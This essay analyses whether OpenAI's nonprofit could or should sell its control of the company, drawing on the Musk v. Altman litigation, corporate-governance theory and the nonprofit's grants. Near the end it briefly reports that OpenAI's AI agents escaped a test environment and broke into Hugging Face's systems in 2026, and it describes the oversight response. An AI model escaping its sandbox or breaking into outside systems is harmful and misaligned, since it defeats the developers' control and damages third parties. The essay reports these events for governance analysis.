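In 2025 the coalition argued that ending nonprofit control would do irreparable harm, but it later told the SEC in a letter that the same control could hurt investors. Both can be true, since a charity that puts safety first may well cost shareholders money. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it has no duty to preserve a charity's purpose. OpenAI could satisfy the agency by describing the nonprofit's powers clearly, and investors who read that description might then press harder for the nonprofit to give up those powers.

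### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter explain why investors might want that. They write about companies that take investors' money but let a self-appointed group, whom they call "guardians", decide how much profit to sacrifice for a mission. They find only three companies where guardians can override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

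When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the brand a board of largely independent directors, who chose their own successors and protected its social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The board's decision harmed investors, and it backfired in 2022, when Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

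Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" in the board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. The board nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, Altman returned within days, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competitors. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

OpenAI's nonprofit has money at risk. Fried and Reiter think this may make its directors slightly less willing to sacrifice profit, because a richer nonprofit has more to give away. If the nonprofit sold all its ordinary shares and kept the Class N stock, its directors would lose that reason to put profit ahead of safety, and investors would have the most reason to fear its control.

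The comparison between Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI is a useful warning that legal control can backfire, but it does not show that the nonprofit should sell. It rests on only two episodes, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' motives in both are uncertain. They also take no position on whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Both boards failed partly because other people had power the boards lacked. Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. One could conclude that such boards need more support, though Fried and Reiter object that rivals will take up whatever projects one cautious developer abandons.

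Charitable bodies control Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, both listed companies, seemingly without such trouble. Fried and Reiter argue that those bodies mainly want the companies to make money, as other shareholders do. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may have to stop the company from making money.

Fried and Reiter's preferred protection for investors is Anthropic's "kill switch". A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority must be. They accept that the switch also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

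OpenAI's shareholders have no equivalent. To create one, the PBC would almost certainly have to reduce the rights of the Class N stock, so the nonprofit would have to consent and give California 21 days' notice. The nonprofit would sell nothing and keep its stock, but it would control OpenAI only as long as the shareholders tolerated its decisions. Its directors would have to explain how agreeing to that helped AGI benefit humanity.

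## What Musk v. Altman decided about the charitable trust

No court reviewed the October 2025 settlement, but a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit about OpenAI's charitable status. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and the jury did not consider whether the nonprofit may sell control of the company.

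### Musk's claim and the critics' claim

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. He argued that these gifts created a charitable trust and that the defendants breached it by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-making business.

Critics of the 2024 plan base their argument on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which governs all its assets, regardless of who donated them. Because Musk instead based his claim on his own gifts, he had to prove what he and the other founders had agreed about his money.

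The two sides also disagree about when OpenAI went wrong. *Not for Private Gain* defends the 2019 structure because it put the nonprofit in charge of the company. Musk argues that this structure was part of the breach. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) quotes Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, as testifying before trial that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but "earlier" restructurings.

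Either claim could succeed without the other. A nonprofit that sold control for cash would still be a nonprofit, so the sale would not clearly break Musk's second condition. Even if Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, the certificate would still bind the directors.

### The ruling of March 2025

The case came closest to the question of selling control at the preliminary injunction stage, before the trial. In November 2024, four weeks before OpenAI published its plan, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for an injunction to stop the nonprofit from converting to a for-profit business or transferring important assets. He had to show that he would probably win, that without an injunction he would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured granting one.

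The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused Musk's request in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), calling his chance of winning on the trust claim a "toss-up". He had no contract or gift document to support the claim, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

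Gonzalez Rogers was more sympathetic to Musk on what should follow if a trust existed. She thought that protecting it would serve the public interest, and that an injunction would be fair because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed with Musk's lawyers that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took her to mean that OpenAI's plan might well have "a serious flaw".

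Critics of a sale could cite the judge's remark about irreparable harm, which means harm that a later payment would not repair. But she was referring to the use of tax-deductible gifts to build a private business. She did not discuss control of AGI or a charity that received full price for what it gave up. She also quoted the nonprofit's 2015 purpose clause, about funding research and sharing technology, rather than the 2020 version the critics rely on.

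Gonzalez Rogers also noted that Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Someone who offers to buy a charity's assets can't easily argue that no payment would make up for their transfer.

### California refuses to let Musk sue for the state

Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, also tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. These claims were closer to the critics' argument because they concerned the duties OpenAI's leaders owed to the nonprofit.

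Under California law, only a few parties can sue a charity's directors for self-dealing: the attorney general, the charity itself or a member acting in its name, a current director or officer, and a "relator", someone the attorney general has allowed to bring the case. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI, so Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their self-dealing claim in March. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected their fiduciary duty claims for the same reason.

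They had asked California to make them relators, but the attorney general's office refused on 14 April 2025. Its letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), said that a relator should generally have no personal stake and that Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". The office declined to reconsider in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

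Because of the refusal, Musk could sue only for himself, as a donor. The refusal did not mean that California approved of OpenAI's plan, which OpenAI dropped three weeks after the April letter.

### Why a donor could sue at all

OpenAI argued that even a donor had no right to enforce a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument on 15 January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

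Until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. In *Holt*, the case about the osteopathic college, the California Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees. It did so partly because leaving enforcement to one official had practical problems. The court was less worried about harassing lawsuits from trustees than from the general public, because trustees were few and already responsible for the charity.

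Later courts let some donors sue. In *L.B. Research* (2005), a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that sent the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified, and a California court let the donor sue. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that American courts often follow, ruled out lawsuits by the person who created a trust. The 2012 edition allows them, and Gonzalez Rogers followed it.

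OpenAI also argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply to a Delaware charity. The judge disagreed because the nonprofit had built up its assets and done most of its work in California. Critics could cite this ruling to argue that California law also governs other disputes about OpenAI, but she decided only who may sue and did not address what directors may do with the nonprofit's control.

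Most donors would still have no trust to enforce, because a gift can create one only if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, and not for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for general purposes and Musk said they came with conditions, so Gonzalez Rogers sent the dispute to trial.

### What the evidence showed about control

Documents uncovered in the lawsuit also show that in 2019 the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" the intellectual property it had developed to the new company. This matters to the dispute over selling control because, after the move, the nonprofit could direct OpenAI's research mainly by controlling the company.

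In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft restructuring plans. One aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Tax law forbids a charity to operate for private benefit, so OpenAI's leaders were presumably worried that running an increasingly commercial business would endanger the nonprofit's tax status. They were therefore considering ending nonprofit control almost three years before the 2024 plan, and for a different reason from the need for capital that they later emphasised.

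OpenAI also testified that investors' caps under the 2019 structure totaled more than $250 billion, and that investors had to receive all of it before the nonprofit shared in what remained. If the total had stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth more than 26% of the shares once profits passed about $340 billion. Later investments raised the total, so the real threshold was probably higher.

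The expert evidence did less to clarify what control was worth. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion he attributed to Musk's gifts. He put no separate value on control. He also treated the nonprofit as the only OpenAI defendant that had gained, so under Musk's original request for more than $100 billion, part of the nonprofit's wealth would have gone to Musk.

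The experts on nonprofits disagreed about whether OpenAI's governance was normal for a charity, not about whether a board may sell control. Musk's lawyers also treated the 2025 restructuring as a minor part of the case before trial. In March 2026 his lead trial lawyer told Gonzalez Rogers that he would mention that it had happened but not go into much detail.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands to ask that any money go to the charity, that Altman and Brockman lose their posts, and that the court undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and that the court would displace the attorneys general. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk then dropped his fraud claims, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense).

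### The verdict

The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, it unanimously decided that Musk had brought both claims too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form.

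Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he sued in August 2024, his trust claim was late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him proposed terms for the new company in 2018 and a draft of its announcement in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He said he learned the full extent of the change only later.

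The jury's finding was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers had to make the decision. She accepted the finding the same day and, as Fortune (2026) reports, dismissed both claims "as untimely". WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed too, because it depended on the trust claim.

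Gonzalez Rogers therefore decided that Musk had waited too long to sue. She didn't decide whether his gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had breached it, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose or support what Musk wrote afterwards, that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). No decision had been reported by early December 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

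The advisory jury makes the appeal slightly unusual. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, though using a jury helps make the outcome look legitimate. Even if Musk won the appeal, the next question would be whether his gifts had created a trust, which a court could answer without deciding whether the nonprofit may sell control.

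### Who could challenge a later sale

If the nonprofit sold its Class N stock, Musk's defeat would not make the sale lawful. The sale would be a new event, so the time limit for challenging it would probably start over. But a donor would still have to prove that the conditions of a gift covered control of the company. Musk could not point to a written agreement even for the simpler condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

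A director who opposed the sale would have a better chance, since *Holt* protects the right of a charity's trustees to sue. But OpenAI's two boards overlap so much that the public can't count on a director to object. The researchers who took lower pay to work for a nonprofit would probably have no right to sue over its purpose, and neither would ordinary members of the public, although that purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

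Musk's lawsuit shows both the reason for these limits and their drawback. He was a competitor and a would-be buyer, so California had good reason not to let him act for the public. But his lawsuit revealed internal documents that the public might not have seen otherwise. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance.

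The attorneys general could still sue, since they do not need to show a special interest and did not bring the claims that failed. They can also use what Musk's lawyers found. Teri Olle of EyesOnOpenAI, in a statement from the Economic Security Project, cites "new evidence" from the lawsuit and asks Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. If Bonta or his Delaware counterpart challenged a sale of control, a court might have to answer the question that Musk's case left open.

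## Whether money could buy the influence that control gives

Not for Private Gain argues that no amount of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of OpenAI does. Nobody can measure how well either would serve that purpose, but it is possible to work out what would have to be true for the claim to hold. The nonprofit's grants since late 2025 also provide a little evidence.

### When a price exists

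Let *c* be the amount by which controlling OpenAI advances the nonprofit's purpose, and *b(m)* the amount by which the nonprofit could advance it by spending *m* dollars as well as possible. A sale for *m* dollars serves the purpose at least as well as keeping control if *b(m)* ≥ *c*. An acceptable price exists if at least one sum meets that condition. "No price" means that *b(m)* stays below *c* however large *m* becomes.

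Extra money should never do harm, so *b(m)* should never fall as *m* grows. The claim is therefore true only if the benefit of money levels off below the benefit of control. That could well happen, because grants need people who can do the work and, for some research, access to models that only the developers have. More money stops providing these past a certain point.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily the answer can change. Suppose the nonprofit measures its success by how many percentage points it cuts from the chance that AGI turns out badly. Grants totaling *m* billion dollars cut *b(m)* = 4*m*/(*m* + 50) points, so the first $50 billion cuts 2 points and no amount can cut more than 4. Control cuts 10 points if OpenAI's decisions determine how AGI turns out, and none if they don't.

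If there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's decisions determine the outcome, control is worth 6 points on average, and no sum of money can match it. At 20%, control is worth only 2 points, and $50 billion would do as much good.

| Chance that OpenAI's decisions settle the outcome | Value of control | Sum that does as much good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | $50 billion |
| 30% | 3 points | $150 billion |
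| 38% | 3.8 points | $950 billion |
| 40% or more | 4 points or more | None |

Just below 40%, the price rises so steeply that no real buyer could pay it, and a critic of a sale needs to show only that.

### What a contract with the buyer would miss

If the nonprofit sold control of OpenAI, it could not use the money to buy control of another leading developer. Google's founders hold about half the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. At Anthropic, the trustees who choose most of the directors also choose one another, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. The nonprofit could buy ordinary shares in some of these companies, but those shares would not give it the power to decide what the companies build.

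If the nonprofit sold control, it might require the buyer to sign a contract to test OpenAI's models thoroughly and put safety first. Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist who signed the April 2025 letter, shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work that explains what such a contract would leave out. The letter doesn't mention his theory, though it closely fits the letter's argument.

Hart developed the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. It starts from the observation that people who sign a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen, and cannot describe everything they do foresee in terms a court could check. Eventually something happens that the contract does not cover, and somebody has to decide what to do. Hart calls the power to make those decisions "residual control rights", and in the theory, owning an asset mainly means holding them. Who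 owns the asset therefore matters even if the contract is well written and the price is fair.

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny later applied this to prisons. A government's contract with a private prison company can specify the size of the cells, but not every situation in which guards may use force. A company that keeps whatever it saves has a reason to spend less on what the contract leaves out, such as the quality of the guards.

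An AI developer faces many more decisions that nobody can write down in advance. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Someone negotiating a sale in December 2024 could have required "adequate testing", but could hardly have specified what OpenAI should do after such an incident. Rose Chan Loui recalls in Chicago Booth Review that former OpenAI director Helen Toner once suggested the mission might even require shutting OpenAI down. No buyer would sign a contract that allowed for that, but a nonprofit in control could do it without a buyer's agreement.

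Hart's theory gives the nonprofit a reason to keep control of the decisions that matter most for AGI, but it could still sell control of the rest. A contract can't list every decision, but it can specify who will make decisions of a certain kind, as the Safety and Security Committee's contract does for releases. Chan Loui has suggested that the nonprofit could become a minority shareholder with "outsized voting rights" over safety, since it needs the power to stop something dangerous more than it needs money.

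Under the theory, people can also bargain after something unforeseen happens. A foundation that learned of a dangerous release could offer the company money to delay it. But it would have to find out in time and pay again for each new model. A company that knew the foundation would pay could make money by threatening to release dangerous models. The nonprofit currently controls the company, so it can order a delay without paying anyone, although the delay may lower the value of its own shares.

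### Amoral drift

A buyer that meant to keep its promises might still abandon them. Hart and his fellow signatory Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies give up social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how Hart and Zingales think this happens.

1. A bidder offers to buy a "clean" company at a high price, planning to raise its profits by making it "dirty", for example by letting it pollute.

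2. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean. But in a large listed company, one person's shares almost never decide the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it, and most take the money.

3. The directors can see this coming. To keep their jobs, they make the company dirty themselves before a bidder does.

Directors may do the same even without a bidder, because many believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares. Hart and Zingales think this belief is wrong.

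The nonprofit's Class N stock prevents the first of these steps at OpenAI, because even a bidder who bought every ordinary share could not choose the board. Hart and Zingales list a charitable foundation with an entrenched board among the ways a founder can keep a company clean. If the nonprofit gave up the Class N stock and OpenAI's votes spread among thousands of public shareholders, the company would be much more exposed to the process they describe.

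Hart and Zingales also argue that money can be a poor way to repair the damage, because some harms are hard to separate from the business that causes them. They are responding to a possible defense of Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit, which is that shareholders who care about pollution can spend their dividends on cleaning it up. Not burning coal reduces pollution more efficiently than scrubbing it out of the air afterwards. If AGI is like coal in this respect, a foundation that sold OpenAI and funded safety work would be paying to undo harm it could have prevented for less money.

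Some risks from AI are hard to reduce without the developer's cooperation, but others aren't. If a developer releases a model that deceives its users, outside researchers can do little until the developer changes the model. But a city can improve ventilation in its buildings to protect people from engineered diseases without any developer's help.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter then uses the theory to criticize nonprofit control. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by limiting the power of shareholders while giving large stakes in future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit for the same reason shareholders do, and an AI developer can't easily replace them. The chapter therefore predicts that both companies will drift toward profit despite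 the limits on shareholders.

If that prediction is right, control serves the charitable purpose less than its legal powers suggest, and a sale is easier to defend. But the chapter relies heavily on one episode, Altman's return in November 2023, and it appeared before the 2025 restructuring required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It also cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. These companies appear to resist pressure for profit better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI's two boards are nearly identical, so instead of selling its control, the nonprofit could make it more effective by separating the boards.

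### Control of one developer among several

When Altman, Musk and Brockman founded OpenAI, Google's DeepMind was the only major company openly trying to build AGI. By 2026 OpenAI shared the lead with Google and Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its performance that quarter was nearly 20% below internal projections. In the invented example, this weaker position would lower the chance that OpenAI's decisions settle the outcome, and some price could then make up for losing control, where before none could.

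The extent to which competition reduces the value of control depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from accidents, each developer adds to it separately. Suppose OpenAI and four other developers each pose the same small risk. A nonprofit that made OpenAI perfectly safe would remove about a fifth of the total risk, whatever the others did. Grants that cut each developer's risk by a fifth would reduce the total by roughly the same amount.

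If the danger comes from whoever reaches AGI first, control could be worth much less. A delay at OpenAI would help only if the developer that overtook it was more careful or used the extra time well, and it would do harm if that developer was less careful.

In her discussion with Zingales, the journalist Bethany McLean asked why it matters who comes first if others can catch up almost at once. She understood that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had advanced largely by building on OpenAI's work. Such quick catching up makes leadership less valuable. But if competitors copy what OpenAI releases, the nonprofit's control also has a wider effect, because a decision to hold a model back delays the copies too.

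Money can reach every developer, and a standard that all of them adopted could do more than the best decisions of one. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, says it wants to fund independent tests of AI models, stronger industry standards, and basic research to prevent safety problems or catch them early. In the invented example, if such work raised the most that grants could achieve from 4 points to 8, the nonprofit's price for control would be $150 billion, even with OpenAI at 60%.

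Some of this work does not depend on the developers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs the nonprofit's "AI resilience" programme, which prepares society for the risks of AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. The nonprofit now regards that as "only one part of the puzzle". Its plans include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical treatments that would help against many different pathogens. These would protect people whichever company's model a terrorist had used, whereas control of OpenAI could not protect them against the use of a competitor's model.

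Outside researchers depend on the developers for some of the most important work on alignment. In a statement on independent alignment research, OpenAI says that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore", though it adds that the field also needs independent work to open up new directions. A foundation could rent the computing power, but a developer can refuse access to its unreleased models and ignore what the researchers find.

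A law could compel developers to give access, so a large campaign for regulation is probably the most powerful use of the money. But US tax law restricts how much lobbying a charity may do, so the nonprofit could not spend $150 billion lobbying for a safety law, though it could fund policy research and public education on a huge scale.

Control also gives the nonprofit some influence over regulation. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that OpenAI supported AI regulation in public while privately lobbying against it. A nonprofit that controls the company can appoint directors who would stop the lobbying. After a sale, the nonprofit could make grants for public oversight, but OpenAI's lobbyists might work against that oversight.

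An independent nonprofit could also regain influence over AGI by funding another developer, as Chan Loui proposed. But a leading developer can already raise vast sums from investors, so even a very large grant might not change which company develops AGI first. If the nonprofit chose the wrong developer, a gift without voting rights would not let it correct the mistake.

### What the nonprofit has funded

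When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit committed $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. It gave no timetable, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. It granted about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes. Almost all of that was the first $40.5 million from a fund for American community groups, which went to 208 of them as unrestricted grants, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

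The nonprofit's giving has grown quickly since. In March 2026, Taylor wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including the first part of the $25 billion. At that point it was still looking for an executive director, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also planned to build up its capacity to make grants. The sums it has announced since then include:

- $100 million in April for the first life-science grants, with an emphasis on Alzheimer's disease.
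- More than $130 million for AI resilience, which Zaremba wrote that the nonprofit was "working to finalize".
- More than $125 million in September for open scientific datasets, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain. One project will help researchers predict how the body absorbs drugs.
- $50 million in October for 163 community nonprofits, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which work in areas such as social services, the arts and local journalism.
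- A $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

By early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approvals met its first-year target for commitments early. This counts against the view that a foundation this size could not find enough to fund.

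Most of the announced money is for spreading the benefits of AI or helping people adapt to it. The certificate of incorporation arguably allows this spending, but the spending doesn't replace control, because it has no effect on how anyone builds AGI. Only the AI resilience grants include work on how AGI is built, and they cover four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, young people, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba doesn't say how the grants are divided, but if each area received an equal share, about $33 million would go to model safety.

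The nonprofit's $25 billion would be a lot of money for independent researchers. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project, whose partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and agencies from several governments. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it chose 60 projects or researchers in its first round. The nonprofit could pay for a fund of that size several hundred times over.

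The grants are small compared with what companies spend developing AI. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026. The nonprofit's pledge of $1 billion for the year is about 2% of that shortfall. Its $130 million for AI resilience would cover the shortfall for about a day, and the entire $25 billion it has promised would cover it for less than seven months. At $1 billion a year, the nonprofit would need 25 years to spend the full amount.

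A single spending decision by OpenAI can match a year of the nonprofit's giving. In September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, as much as the nonprofit had pledged for all its programmes that year. The nonprofit appoints the directors who oversee the company's budget, but doesn't set the budget itself.

Despite these comparisons, grants could still be useful, because safety research costs far less than training a frontier model. The most that money could achieve is also unknown, since the nonprofit has barely begun to spend. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year. The nonprofit, which Altman has described as a public charity, would be exempt from that rule, but 5% of the $167 billion it reported at the end of 2025 would be more than $8 billion a year. Spending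 most of that on AGI safety and oversight for several years would make it much clearer where the benefits level off.

### How much a further payment would add

The nonprofit now has wealth as well as control, so the case for a future sale depends on how much good the *additional* money would do.

If *w* is the nonprofit's existing wealth and *p* is the payment for control, the sale serves the purpose only if *b(w + p)* − *b(w)* is at least *c*. This assumes that control is worth the same however rich the nonprofit is. In the invented example, if OpenAI's decisions have a 20% chance of settling the outcome, control is worth 2 points, and a nonprofit with no money would accept $50 billion for it. A nonprofit that already has $150 billion can achieve 3 of the possible 4 points with grants. More money could add at most 1 point, so no payment would be enough.

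The 2025 restructuring made the "no price" claim easier to defend, even though it also narrowed the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit is committing about $1 billion a year from holdings of well over $100 billion, so it isn't short of money in the long run.

The nonprofit might be short of cash, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. McLean warned in 2025 that OpenAI's valuation could become "zero tomorrow" if the company lost its lead. That would destroy much of the nonprofit's wealth along with the value of its control, which is an argument for selling control early for cash. But the nonprofit could reduce the risk by gradually selling ordinary shares instead of control.

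## Whether the nonprofit has used its control

Keeping control while selling shares makes sense only if the nonprofit's directors are able and willing to use that control. They have openly used it against the company's chief executive once, when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

### Altman's dismissal and return

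Most of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman were independent and had no stake in the company. Aprill and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, concluded from public reports that these directors thought Altman was too secretive for them to supervise. One of them, Helen Toner, wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that she had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She and Altman had apparently clashed over a report she co-wrote, describing how ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews.

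Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the main operating subsidiary, quickly hired Altman and Brockman. Investors and employees also had money at stake, since the company was worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Within days the board took Altman back. Of the independent directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer at board meetings.

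The board's legal power had worked as designed. Altman's dismissal took effect at once, no investor had the right to reverse it, and he could return only because the board agreed. But the directors had no way to keep the company running without him. They owed investors no duty to protect their money, so they could have refused to reinstate him. The staff would then probably have gone to Microsoft, which no charity controls, leaving the nonprofit in control of very little. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman, not the board, seemed to be in charge.

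Dismissing a popular chief executive is probably the hardest way for the nonprofit to use its control, because it gives the whole staff a reason to leave together. Staff would accept a delay to a model much more easily, and some may even want one. A long halt could still provoke a similar revolt, particularly since OpenAI's valuation in spring 2026 was about ten times its valuation in November 2023.

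### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The nonprofit's main tool for delaying a model is its Safety and Security Committee. In 2025, the attorneys general preserved the committee's power to halt releases. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its only job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he helped oversee his own work. The committee now has a right of approval, and its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the company's board.

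The best evidence on whether the nonprofit has used its control is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which had delayed the model too. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

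This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it shows that the committee has had some effect. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The committee dates from 2024, so the delays may have happened before the restructuring. OpenAI was also defending itself in court against a claim that it had abandoned its charitable mission, which gave its directors a reason to present the nonprofit's oversight as effective. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for things the company is willing to do.

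Little else about the committee's work is public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive.

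Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit can veto the company's releases.

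### The response to the incidents of 2026

The committee faced its most serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee oversees safety decisions of this kind, but Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told it about the warning signs.

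OpenAI's public response after the disclosure was more substantial:

- On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report a month later.
- By 18 August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.
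- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated its new model Astra as its first to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. It released Astra within days, with stronger safeguards.
- In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

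The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch story reprinted as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), so it presumably approved that one. OpenAI had not yet produced the written standards it had promised. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model became critically capable, but Astra reached that level first. In August OpenAI promised to make the update.

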